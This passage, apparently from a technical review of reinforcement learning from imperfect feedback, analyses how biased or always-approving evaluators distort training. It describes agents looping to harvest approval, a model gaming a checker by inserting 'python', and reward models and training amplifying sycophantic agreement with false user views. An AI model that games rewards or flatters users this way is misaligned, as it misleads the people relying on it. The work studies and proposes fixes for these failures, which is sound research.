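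The distribution of errors within groups also mattered. At an error rate of 10%, reversing whole groups left the final score at 88.3, against 88.4 for clean training, while reversing the results of individual programs lowered it to 86.3. These comparisons rest on a few runs each, but the pattern is plausible because reversing a whole group flips the sign of every advantage without changing its size, so correct groups can outweigh reversed ones. A yes-man who scores a whole group does even less harm, because the advantages are all zero. If each evaluator in the 80% pool scored complete groups, four groups in five would provide no training signal and the fifth would contain no errors.

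*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of errors by verifiers, the automatic checkers that score answers in this kind of training. Several results fit the $J$ formula. For example, Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, which gives a $J$ of 0.2, the same as the pool above. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a standard mathematics test, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards.

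Llama-3.1-8B was an exception in the same study. It collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards, even though $J$ was 0.4. Conversely, a model can improve when the rewards contain nothing to learn from. Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards, and its score on the mathematics test rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Gupta and Joshi list three competing explanations: a side effect of the training algorithm that strengthens the model's existing habits, test questions that the model had already seen, and the model's general strength. A rising score therefore doesn't prove that the evaluators supplied any information.

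The formula also assumes that the evaluator's errors are random among answers of equal quality. Egashira and colleagues tested a violation of this assumption by making a checker approve any answer that contained the word "python". The model learned to include the word, and its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A model can't learn any such pattern from an evaluator who approves everything, but it can from one who approves 98% of answers and rejects only those that admit uncertainty. The approval rates of these two evaluators are nearly the same, so telling them apart requires looking at which answers are rejected.

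### When the median fails

Yes-men can make the median score worse than the mean, even though developers who distrust some evaluators often switch to the median because a few extreme scores can't move it far.

In this example, ten evaluators each score two actions, with latent rewards of 0.9 and 0.1. Two evaluators are honest, three are inverted and report 1 minus the latent reward, and five are yes-men. The example leaves out random errors for now.

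| Evaluators | Score for the good action | Score for the bad action |
|---|---|---|
| 2 honest | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 inverted | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 yes-men | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Median of all ten | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The mean favours the bad action because the inverted evaluators outnumber the honest ones. The yes-men, who are half the panel, halve the bad action's lead. Without them, the means would be 0.42 for the good action and 0.58 for the bad one.

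The median of ten scores is the midpoint between the fifth and the sixth. For both actions, the top five scores are all 1.0 and the next highest is 0.9, so the median is 0.95. Small random errors would slightly favor the bad action, because it has three scores near 0.9 while the other has two, and the highest of three tends to exceed the highest of two.

If a sixth yes-man replaces one inverted evaluator, the median becomes 1.0 for every action, good or bad. The mean doesn't distinguish the two actions either, because the scores from the two honest and two inverted evaluators cancel out, leaving both actions at 0.80.

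The mean does better than the median if no evaluator's scores are inverted. With four honest evaluators and six yes-men, the means are 0.96 for the good action and 0.64 for the bad one, so they are in the right order and far apart. The median is still 1.0 for both. A majority vote on approval fails in the same way, because six yes-men can approve anything. The median discards the honest scores for the bad action because they are the outliers on this panel, whereas the usual argument for the median assumes that most scores are roughly right and a few are far off.

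Random errors can restore some of the lost information by mixing honest scores with the yes-men's, but this effect isn't dependable. In a simulation where 80% of the evaluators were unreliable, Ghasemi and Crowley found that a median-based method did worse than a naive baseline.

### Tasks that last longer when every step earns approval

So far, each task has ended after one scored action. Many tasks take several steps, and the learner can affect how many. An evaluator who approves every step gives more extra reward to a long attempt than to a short one, so the extra reward is no longer the same for every course of action.

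Reinforcement learning usually weights future rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that a reward $k$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^k$ of its value. Suppose a robot has to reach a goal worth 20 points, and an evaluator gives it 1 point for every step it takes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, walking in circles forever is worth

$$1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-0.99} = 100.$$

A robot ten steps from the goal can collect only about 28 points by going there, because reaching the goal ends the episode and the approvals stop. It collects more by circling, even when it is closer to the goal, because finishing is better only if the goal is worth more than 100 points. With $\gamma = 0.9$, circling is worth only 10 points, so the robot heads for the goal.

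Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, named this the "positive circuits" problem. A circuit is a sequence of steps that returns the learner to where it started, and it is positive if it earns more reward than punishment on each lap. Without discounting, repeating a positive circuit forever earns more than any finite reward. One such circuit is enough to cause the problem, so the trainer doesn't have to approve everything.

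Human trainers tend to reward more than they punish. Knox and Stone cite an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal in which 16 of 18 people gave more rewards than punishments in the first quarter of training, when the agent was generally at its worst. In their own data from 46 people who taught agents to play Tetris or drive a simulated car up a hill, 45 gave more reward than punishment and one gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents couldn't clear ten lines in a game gave more reward than punishment.

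A more recent pilot, *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (Eggers, Dai and Gombolay, 2025), controlled how much failure people saw. Fourteen people watched recordings of a robot arm moving a soft toy, half of them deliberate failures, and pressed one key for good behaviour and another for bad. They averaged 1.71 positive presses for each negative one when the robot had a plain face and 2.65 when it had a cute one, though the difference may be due to chance (p = 0.061). Some positive presses were probably fair, since a failed attempt can include good moves.

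A trainer who gives mostly positive feedback can still be informative. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) reports that 69.8% of the feedback in Thomaz and Breazeal's full results was positive. If half of the actions were good, the bound from the previous section still allows a $J$ of up to 0.6. Such feedback could teach a learner well in a task of fixed length but lead it to repeat a loop of actions when the length varies.

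Knox and Stone tested this with the hill-climbing car. They fitted a reward model to the feedback of each of 19 trainers and let an algorithm learn from each model at different discount factors. At $\gamma = 1$, the car performed as badly as possible with all 19 models, reaching the 400-step limit. At 0.99, it did so with 18. All five of the failing agents that the researchers watched were repeating a loop. Yet with every model, the car earned more reward per attempt at $\gamma = 1$ than at $\gamma = 0$. This is a simple case of objective decoupling, since approval rose as performance collapsed.

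Those trainers had taught agents that maximized only immediate reward, and might have behaved differently with agents that also counted future reward. Knox and Stone therefore ran a second experiment in which 42 people, recruited online, each trained an agent with a fixed discount factor to cross a maze of 30 cells. Success again fell as the discount factor rose. Of the 42 resulting reward models, 35 contained a positive circuit, including half of the models from people who had mostly punished.

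The second experiment also shows that trainers adapt. At discount factors of 0.99 and above, most of them gave more punishment than reward. One trainer, whose agent had a discount factor of 0.9, said that "Only [the punishment] key stroke worked." *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) likewise reports mostly negative feedback at the start of a navigation task. People often favor positive feedback, but this varies with the task and with how the agent responds.

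The problem can also appear when the feedback comes from a model instead of a person. In some forms of imitation learning, a second model scores each step by how closely it resembles an expert's behaviour. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) shows that if these scores are always positive, the agent may loop instead of completing the task, because every extra step adds reward. An AI agent that gets approval after every step of a long job can also collect more reward by adding steps, unlike a chatbot that gets one score per answer.

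There are several ways to remove the incentive:

- **Discount heavily.** This worked best in Knox and Stone's experiments with tasks that end at a goal. But a learner that ignores the future needs a trainer to judge every step, and it can't work out its own route to a distant goal.
- **Keep the task going.** Knox and Stone also had the agent return to the start after reaching the goal, without treating this as an ending. Finishing then no longer cuts off the approvals, and the agents learned well even at high discount factors below 1. Positivity caused trouble again when the algorithm updated mainly the states near the agent.
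- **Fix the length.** *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) removed episodes of variable length, for the different reason that an early ending can reveal what the task is. If every attempt has the same number of steps, constant approval adds the same total to all of them.
- **Treat feedback as a comment.** *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) argues that people who press a button mean "that was good", and that a learner shouldn't add up such comments like income.

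Removing positive feedback altogether would also break the circuits. But trainers use praise and criticism in different ways, and *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021) warns that complex tasks may become harder to learn without praise.

Eggers and colleagues tried a milder version, in which the algorithm randomly turns some approvals into disapprovals once a user has approved too many poor actions. When a user approves everything, this lowers the average reward per step and makes circling less attractive, but it can't add information missing from the feedback. The method also needs the environment's own reward to recognise poor actions, and developers often use human feedback because they have no such reward.

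### Approval that reaches only some actions

Yes-men can also reverse a ranking without any loops if they judge some actions more often than others. For example, a customer-service bot might be able to answer a difficult question itself, with a latent reward of 0.4, or pass it to a specialist, with a latent reward of 0.8. Specialists honestly score the cases they receive. Customers score the bot's own answers, and many give everything full marks, a score of 1. If these yes-men supply a share $w$ of the scores for the bot's answers, and the other scores are honest, those answers average $0.4 + 0.6w$. Once $w$ passes two-thirds, the average exceeds 0.8, and the bot learns to stop passing cases on.

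Nobody in this example prefers the bot's answers to the specialist's. The bias varies by action only because different evaluators judge different actions, whereas an evaluator who rewards agreement creates such a bias by responding to the answer itself. A developer can avoid the first kind of bias by assigning evaluators to actions at random, which spreads the yes-men evenly and restores the harmless case of equal dilution.

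When people choose what to rate, ratings can't be assigned at random. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues note in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) that trainers give a lot of feedback early in training and very little later. If a system counts silence as zero, a yes-man's early approvals reward the clumsy first attempts, while better behaviour later earns nothing. If it counts only the approvals and disapprovals it receives, the two periods look equally good. So the harm depends partly on how the developer treats missing scores.

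### Approval as permission

If an evaluator inflates every approval score by the same amount, the inflation cancels out when two actions are compared. It does not cancel out when approval is used as permission, as in a safety sign-off, because the evaluator is judging whether one particular action is good enough and has no second action to compare it with.

Suppose an AI agent proposes 1,000 changes to a company's software, and 20 of them are dangerous. A careful reviewer who approves 95% of safe changes and 5% of dangerous ones lets through 1 dangerous change among about 930. A yes-man who approves 98% of everything lets through about 20 among 980, so the share of dangerous changes is still 2%, the same as before review. But the company may now drop other precautions because each of these changes has been signed off.

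More reviewers help only if the rule for combining their verdicts suits the panel. Take two careful reviewers and three yes-men with these approval rates, and assume that their errors are independent. If a majority can approve a change, a dangerous change passes about 95% of the time, since the yes-men form a majority on their own. If approval has to be unanimous, a dangerous change passes about 0.2% of the time. Unanimity makes the yes-men almost harmless because one honest rejection is enough to block a change, but it also lets a reviewer who rejects everything block every change.

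Approval rates are similarly misleading as a measure of progress. In the pool of 80% yes-men, the approval rate is 90% when half of the answers are bad and 98% when a tenth are, so a fivefold drop in bad answers raises it by only 8 points. A developer who saw only the 90% figure might reasonably conclude that a model giving bad answers half the time was nearly finished.

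## When approval depends on agreement

Evaluators who reward agreement can make a bad answer score higher than a good one, whereas yes-men who score every answer only shrink the gap between the two, however many there are. In the running example, correcting the user is worth 1.0 and agreeing is worth 0.4. Suppose a share $w$ of the evaluators add 0.8 to the score of the answer that agrees, and the rest score truthfully. That answer then averages $0.4 + 0.8w$, which exceeds the correction's 1.0 once $w$ passes three-quarters.

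When 70% of the evaluators reward agreement, the correction leads by 0.04, and a learner with enough data ends up correcting users every time. At 80%, agreement leads by the same margin, and the learner ends up agreeing every time. The feedback is equally clear in both cases, but at 80% it defines a different goal.

### Why the learner settles on the wrong action

Ghasemi and Crowley define objective decoupling by comparing the policy that is best under the latent reward with the policy that the learner reaches by training on observed feedback. The objectives have decoupled if the learned policy stays worse by a fixed margin however long training continues.

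The paper's main proposition concerns a learner that repeatedly picks one of a finite number of actions. Let $a^*$ be the action with the highest latent reward and $a_{\text{soc}}$ the one with the highest average feedback. The learner's observed regret is the feedback it loses by not always choosing $a_{\text{soc}}$. If the two actions differ, each choice of $a_{\text{soc}}$ loses some latent reward, $\Delta$. In that case, according to the proposition, a learner whose observed regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, $T$, has latent regret that grows in proportion to $T$. Standard algorithms meet this condition, keeping observed regret to roughly $\sqrt{T \ln T}$.

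The proof takes four steps.

1. Every time the learner chooses something other than $a_{\text{soc}}$, it loses at least $\delta$ in average feedback, where $\delta$ is the lead of $a_{\text{soc}}$ over the runner-up.
2. If its observed regret after $T$ rounds is $R_{\text{obs}}$, it can have made such choices at most $R_{\text{obs}}/\delta$ times on average.
3. It therefore chose $a_{\text{soc}}$ in at least $T - R_{\text{obs}}/\delta$ rounds.
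4. Each of those rounds cost $\Delta$ in latent reward. The other rounds can't make up for this, because no action is better than $a^*$.

Putting these together gives

$$R_{\text{latent}} \;\ge\; \Delta\left(T - \frac{R_{\text{obs}}}{\delta}\right).$$

In the version of the running example where every rater adds 0.8, agreement averages 1.2 and correction 1.0, so $\delta = 0.2$ and $\Delta = 0.6$. If the observed regret is exactly $\sqrt{T \ln T}$, then after 10,000 answers the learner has corrected users at most about 1,520 times, and its latent regret is at least about 5,090. After a million answers, it has corrected them at most about 18,600 times, and its latent regret is at least about 589,000. The minimum latent regret per answer rises from 0.51 to 0.59, close to the maximum of 0.6. A learner that chose between the two answers at random would have higher observed regret, but its latent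 regret would average only 0.3 per answer.

The proof requires that one action gets strictly higher feedback. If yes-men score everything 1, $\delta$ is zero and step 2 sets no limit, so the proposition doesn't apply to them.

It also needs the average feedback for each action to stay fixed. This excludes the paper's own learner-confirming evaluators. In the earlier example, their feedback pushes a learner that starts below the 80% threshold towards correcting users and one that starts above it towards agreeing with them, so the outcome depends on the starting point.

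A biased minority can produce the same result, although the paper presents it as one about majorities. If scores have no upper limit and the learner averages them, one biased evaluator in ten can be enough. If that evaluator adds 7 points to every agreeing answer, an agreeing answer's average score rises from 0.4 to 1.1.

Most importantly, the proposition assumes that $a_{\text{soc}}$ and $a^*$ differ. Ghasemi and Crowley conclude that decoupling is "a structural inevitability" for standard learners in social settings, but they prove only that a learner will follow feedback if it is misleading. How often real feedback ranks the wrong answer first is an empirical question.

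Ghasemi and Crowley add in their March paper that a cleverer algorithm can't solve the problem using feedback alone. They construct two situations that produce identical feedback but have different best actions. Without audits, meaning checks against known answers, a learner behaves the same way in both situations, so its latent regret grows in proportion to time in at least one.

### How training amplifies a small preference

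The learner in that proposition can settle on a single action. A KL penalty usually stops a language model from doing so, and Shapira and colleagues calculate how much the model's behaviour still changes under the penalty.

As described earlier, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Let $s = 1/\beta$ be the strength of optimisation, so that a weaker penalty means a larger $s$. (Shapira and colleagues write $\beta$ for this strength.) Let $A$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false view and 0 if it corrects it. Taking all averages over the answers of the starting model, the new rate of agreement is $E[A e^{sr}]/E[e^{sr}]$. Subtracting the old rate, $E[A]$, gives

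$$\text{change in agreement} = \frac{E[A e^{sr}] - E[A]\,E[e^{sr}]}{E[e^{sr}]} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A,\, e^{sr})}{E[e^{sr}]}.$$

The denominator is always positive, so agreement rises exactly when the agreeing answers have a higher average $e^{sr}$ than the corrections. The same formula holds for any other behaviour, such as writing long answers, if $A$ marks that behaviour instead.

Let $m_1$ be the average of $e^{sr}$ among agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average among corrections. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$.

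Suppose annotators prefer the agreeing answer in 62% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry formula converts this into a reward lead of $\log(0.62/0.38)$, or about 0.5. If all agreeing answers share one reward and all corrections share another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.5s}$. The table shows how often the model agrees with false statements before and after training.

| Strength of optimisation | Started at 50% | Started at 10% | Started at 1% |
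|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 73% | 23% | 2.7% |
| 5 | 92% | 58% | 11% |
| 10 | 99% | 94% | 60% |

At strength 1, a model that started at 50% agrees exactly as often as annotators prefer agreement. Higher strengths amplify that preference, and at strength 5 a 12-point lean becomes a 42-point lean.

When optimisation is weak, the change is approximately

$$s \times p(1-p) \times (\text{mean reward of agreeing answers} - \text{mean reward of corrections}),$$

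where $p$ is the starting rate of agreement. At strength 0.1 and a starting rate of 50%, this comes to 1.25 percentage points. Shapira and colleagues point out that the factor $p(1-p)$ nearly removes the effect when the starting model almost never agrees. The last column of the table shows that this protection wears off as optimisation gets stronger.

Under stronger optimisation, agreement can fall even when agreeing answers have the higher mean reward, because $e^{sr}$ gives extra weight to the highest rewards. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections have a reward of 0 and the tenth, an unusually good explanation, has 4. Agreeing answers have the higher mean, 1 against 0.4. At strength 0.2, agreement rises from 50% to 52%, but at strength 1 it falls to 30% because the excellent corrections get most of the weight. Agreement can also rise when agreeing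 answers have the lower mean, if a few very persuasive ones outscore everything else.

A similar result holds for best-of-N selection, where the change in agreement is $N\,\mathrm{Cov}(A, U^{N-1})$. Here $U$ is the share of the starting model's answers whose reward is no higher than that of the given answer.

This formula depends only on how the answers rank, so a tiny lead in reward can have a large effect. Suppose the starting model agrees half the time and every agreeing answer scores 0.01 higher than every correction. Best-of-four then picks a correction only when all four answers are corrections, which raises agreement to 94%. With a KL penalty at strength 5, the same lead would raise agreement only to 51%. In practice, the rewards for agreeing answers and corrections overlap, so the effect of best-of-N is usually milder than this.

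### From comparisons to a reward gap

Optimisation can strengthen a reward model's preference for agreement only if the model already has one. Shapira and colleagues trace that preference to the comparisons used to train the reward model, particularly *mixed pairs*, in which one answer agrees with the user and the other corrects them. A comparison between two agreeing answers can't show whether agreement deserves a higher reward than correction.

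For each mixed pair, let $P$ be the probability that an annotator prefers the agreeing answer. Their bias statistic is the average log-odds over all mixed pairs:

$$B = E\left[\log \frac{P}{1-P}\right].$$

If annotators' choices fit the Bradley–Terry formula, and the developer has unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough reward model, $B$ equals the mean reward of agreeing answers minus the mean reward of corrections. A positive difference is called a *reward tilt* towards agreement.

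Real choices may not fit the formula. In one of the paper's counterexamples, with only four answers, $B$ is 0.32 but the fitted reward model favours correction by 0.07. A second theorem limits the effect of such a misfit. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the reward model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by 3 percentage points on average, the tilt can fall short of $B$ by at most 0.33. A preference of 62% would still guarantee a tilt of about 0.16.

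It may seem that a majority preference for agreement must produce a tilt, but averaging log-odds is different from counting wins. Suppose all corrections are equally good. Nine-tenths of the agreeing answers contain a harmless mistake, and annotators prefer them to a correction 60% of the time. The remaining tenth endorse something dangerous, and annotators prefer them 1% of the time. Overall, annotators prefer agreement in 54% of mixed comparisons. Yet the average log-odds are

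$$0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60 \approx -0.09,$$

so the mean reward slightly favours correction. A few lopsided defeats have outweighed many narrow wins.

Shapira and colleagues prove that this is possible with a majority of any size, but in practice it matters only for small majorities. For a 75% majority to produce no tilt, annotators would have to reject some of the agreeing answers at odds of more than 40,000 to one.

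The missing tilt gives little protection even when the majority is small. If the starting model in this example agrees half the time, the theorem on odds implies that agreement falls only at strengths below about 0.1. It rises to 57% at strength 1 and 87% at strength 5. Training removes the dangerous answers and makes the popular ones more common, so the model agrees with false statements more often, though less dangerously.

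### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested three public reward models trained on human comparisons, ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from a collection of factual questions with a user's opinion added. In some, the user suggests an answer, for example that muscle turns into fat without exercise, and adds "but I'm really not sure". In others, the user responds to the model's answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

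For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 agreeing answers by instructing a model to support the user, and 64 corrections by instructing it to put factual accuracy first. The reward models scored all 128. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. This share was similar across reward models and question sets, and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" prompts.

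A reward model with no bias toward agreement or correction would show a positive tilt on about half of the prompts by chance. These reward models therefore favoured correction on most prompts, but not on a large minority.

The exact percentage is uncertain for two reasons. The instruction to support the user may also have made the agreeing answers more confident or encouraging, and the researchers didn't control for length or tone. Their prompt templates also include one in which the user suggests the *correct* answer, so agreement deserves a higher reward there.

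The second experiment tested whether the tilt predicts behaviour. The researchers divided the prompts by the sign of their tilt and applied best-of-N selection to answers from a different model, which they hadn't told to agree with the user or correct them. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive tilt and less often on prompts with a negative one. The same reward model measured the tilt and selected the answers, so this isn't independent evidence that the reward model is biased. It does show that a tilt measured on scripted answers carries over to answers written without such instructions.

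A version of that model trained further by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic over the full set of prompts. The 30–40% figure alone isn't enough to predict this, because the overall change depends on the number of prompts with each sign, the size of the tilts, and how often the starting model agrees.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also supports the link to human comparisons. It compared four reward models with human judges and found that the models favoured agreeable answers about as much as people did. The models differed much more from people in how much they favoured jargon and vague statements. The close match on agreement suggests that reward modelling alone doesn't explain the preference for it.

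Best-of-N selection leaves the model unchanged, so it can't show amplification during training. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, followed a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, as it trained on scores from an AI judge. They had another model write two sets of scoring instructions for each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, with one set emphasising the value and the other its opposite. The set emphasising social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

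The researchers then measured how often the trained models agreed when they shouldn't have. After 10 training steps, models trained to the emphasised instructions did so 0.3 percentage points more often than those trained to the opposite ones. The difference grew to 1.1 points after 250 steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000 (39.9% versus 36.9%). By then, the difference was in the same direction for all 20 values.

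The covariance formula predicts this growth for a judge that favours agreement. The effect is modest, though, and the researchers had picked values likely to show it. When they picked 20 values at random, the differences went in both directions.

A biased reward also can't be the whole explanation for sycophancy. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from five families, ranging from pretrained models to released ones. They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a claim such as "I think the answer is B", and measured how much the claim shifted its answer probabilities. Every pretrained model deferred to such claims before any evaluator had rewarded it for agreeing, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source.

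The tendency to give way in conversation had a different origin. When a user objected without offering a reason or another answer, pretrained models mostly kept their answer, while every later version dropped it more often. Some of those later versions had only learned to imitate example answers and hadn't yet trained on preferences, so developers can introduce this behaviour before they use a reward model.

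Yao and colleagues also found that when the objection named another answer, most of the later models gave up firmly held answers about as readily as loosely held ones. A model's confidence in the facts may therefore protect it less than Shapira and colleagues suggest.

### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of answers that agree with a false view:

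$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - \lambda A \quad \text{if the user's view is false}, \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \frac{1}{s}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

This is the smallest penalty that stops training from raising agreement above its starting level. In the example with a reward lead of 0.5, the penalty is also 0.5, and a model that started at 50% stays at 50%. In the example with the small majority, the penalty at strength 5 is 0.38, but a developer who compared mean rewards would have set it to zero because the means already favour correction.

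The penalty lowers the reward of every agreeing answer to a prompt by the same amount, so it preserves the reward model's ranking among those answers and among the corrections. Shapira and colleagues prove that the policy trained with this penalty is the closest in KL divergence to the ordinary trained policy, among all policies that agree no more often than the starting model. In this sense, the penalty preserves as much as possible of what training was meant to achieve. It doesn't reduce sycophancy that the starting model already had, which matters given what Yao and colleagues found in pretrained models.

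Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt takes a lot of computation and may not carry over to new prompts, so the paper also proposes a single penalty that holds average agreement at its starting level. A steady average can hide a rise in agreement on some prompts. Suppose the reward model scores agreement 0.5 higher than correction on one prompt and 0.5 lower on another, and the starting model agrees half the time on both. At strength 2, agreement rises to 73% on the first prompt and falls to 27% on the second. The average is still 50%, so the single penalty is zero.

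To apply either version, a developer has to detect whether an answer agrees with the user. According to the paper, this is hard to do reliably, since an answer can endorse a view through what it leaves out. The developer also has to know that the user's view is false, because penalising all agreement would teach a model to contradict users who are right. For factual questions, knowing this amounts to having an answer key.

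Detection errors matter more under optimisation than in a simple count. Suppose a detector catches 80% of agreeing answers and never flags a correction by mistake. In the example with a lead of 0.5 at strength 5, agreement reaches 92% without a penalty and still reaches 76% with the penalty of 0.5. Training has favoured the kinds of agreement that the detector misses, which have grown from a fifth of agreeing answers to three-quarters. Even an unlimited penalty would leave agreement at 71%.

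*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) reports this problem in practice. It builds a reward from scores for named behaviours, including sycophancy, so a developer can see how much sycophancy contributes and penalise it. Some sycophancy remained even with large penalties. The paper attributes this partly to imprecise grading. A more sycophantic answer can still win if the grader gives it a lower sycophancy score.

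*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that applied a penalty of this kind to a real reward model. The detector was a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. Papadatos and Freedman's first training examples were opinion questions, but they note that a probe trained on those alone would learn to flag any agreement. They therefore added factual examples in which agreeing with a correct user counted as not sycophantic. With about 400 examples in total, the probe classified 94% of the held-out ones correctly.

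They then asked a language model to comment on 300 poems, sometimes telling it that the user liked or disliked the poem. They measured sycophancy as how much more often the comments became more positive when the user liked a poem than when the user disliked it. GPT-4 judged which comments were more positive. In a check on 20 poems, its verdict changed 17.5% of the time when the order of the comments was reversed, so the researchers ran every comparison in both orders.

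Best-of-N selection made the comments more sycophantic as N rose to 32 when it used the ordinary reward from a reward model called UltraRM. When the researchers subtracted the probe's score from that reward, selection made the comments less sycophantic.

With another reward model, Starling-RM, sycophancy fell as N rose even without the penalty, and the penalty lowered it further. Starling-RM had learned only from AI-generated comparisons, while UltraRM's data included human ones. Papadatos and Freedman suggest that the lack of direct human bias may explain the difference, or that Starling-RM may have been too small to learn a preference for sycophancy.

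The experiment shows that a penalty can reverse the drift, but it doesn't show how much useful feedback was lost, and the paper leaves that trade-off to future work. The paper also warns that probes can be brittle. Selecting the best of 32 answers puts much less pressure on a probe than full training would, since training can change the answers themselves until the probe no longer classifies them correctly.

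### Labelling answers to one's own prompts

Developers would have less need for a penalty if they could collect less biased comparisons. Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators might prefer an agreeing answer because they find it kinder or more supportive, even if they don't share the user's view, or because they share the user's misconception and think the answer is right.

The second reason leads to their *author-coupling conjecture*, which is that training on prompt authors' own judgments produces more sycophantic reward models and policies than training on independent judgments. Someone who judges answers to their own prompt holds any misconception they wrote into it, while an independent annotator may not.

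Changing who labels the answers can reverse which one the reward model scores higher. In an invented example, a fifth of people hold some misconception. They prefer the agreeing answer 90% of the time, and everyone else prefers it 30% of the time. If people who hold the misconception judge the answers to their own prompts, they choose the agreeing answer in 90% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward lead of 2.2. If independent annotators judge the same answers, they choose the agreeing one in 42% of comparisons, and the reward model scores the correcting answer about 0.3 higher.

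Independent labelling would help less with the first reason, since an annotator who dislikes contradicting people may choose the agreeing answer whoever wrote the prompt. It also wouldn't remove errors that most annotators share. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes a similar point about working conditions, which can bias many annotators in the same direction. Checks for disagreement between annotators will then miss the bias.

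No one seems to have tested the conjecture directly yet. The closest evidence comes from the part of Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study that examined three collections of human comparisons. In Chatbot Arena, users vote on answers to their own questions. In HH-RLHF, paid workers choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request. Community Alignment mixes the two arrangements, since its annotators first judged answers to ready-made prompts and then wrote prompts of their own (*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, 2025).

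In all three collections, the more agreeable answer was preferred more often than it was rejected, by 8.6 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, 10.6 in HH-RLHF and 1.5 in Community Alignment. If author coupling were the main cause, Chatbot Arena should probably have had the largest difference. It did for false claims about moral or personal matters, with 23.4 points against 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. But the collections also differ in their topics, their annotators and the instructions the annotators received, so these figures can't establish whether author coupling is the main cause.

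A proper test would keep the prompts and pairs of answers the same and change only who judges them. Each prompt's writer would label its pairs of answers, and a second person would label the same pairs. The researchers would then fit one reward model to each set of labels and compare how strongly the two models favor answers that agree with the prompt's writer.

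## Do human annotators reward agreement?

Annotators tend to prefer answers that agree with the user. In most of the published data, though, the preference is small, and much of it is for answers that agree with a user who is right. A larger weakness is that annotators often don't notice when a confident answer is false.

An annotator who picks a false answer that agrees with the user may like agreement, may believe the answer, or may have clicked without reading. If the annotator likes agreement, the developer can change the instructions or have someone other than the prompt's author judge the answers. An annotator who believes the falsehood needs more time, expertise or a reference to check the answer against. If the annotator isn't reading, the developer can only give that feedback less weight.

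### What predicts a preference

Most later work starts from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took 15,000 random comparisons from the helpfulness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression,

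$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big),$$

where $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $B$ has more and 0 if they tie, and the weight $\alpha_i$ measures how much the feature matters. This is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward that is a weighted sum of features. It predicted 71.3% of choices it hadn't seen, about as many as a preference model (another name for a reward model) with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

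When other features were equal, matching the user's beliefs was among the strongest predictors of which answer annotators preferred. They also tended to prefer truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement remained among the strongest predictors when the researchers dropped parts of the data or individual features, although an authoritative tone sometimes predicted preferences better.

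Even a preference this small can matter under strong optimisation. If every agreeing answer had a 56% chance of beating a disagreeing one, a model that agreed half the time before training would agree 77% of the time after training at strength 5.

However, the regression doesn't isolate agreement with *false* views. GPT-4 judged which answer better matched the user's preferences as well as their beliefs, so a recipe without meat counts as a better match for a vegetarian. The regression also adjusts for truthfulness only as GPT-4 judged it, so it can't fully separate annotators' liking for agreement from their failure to notice errors.

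### Convincing falsehoods

Sharma and colleagues tested agreement with false views using 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment. To make the agreeing answers as persuasive as possible, the researchers told a model to write deceptive paragraphs and used a preference model to pick the best of 4,096 attempts.

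In the first test, the preference model behind Claude 2, which Anthropic had trained on both human and AI judgments, ranked the persuasive falsehood above a bare correction, such as "That seems wrong to me", 95% of the time. This is weak evidence that the model rewards agreement, because a paragraph of argument may score higher than a one-line denial just because it is more detailed. When the correction explained the mistake, the model usually ranked it above the falsehood. But on the hardest eighth of the misconceptions, it still ranked the falsehood higher 45% of the time.

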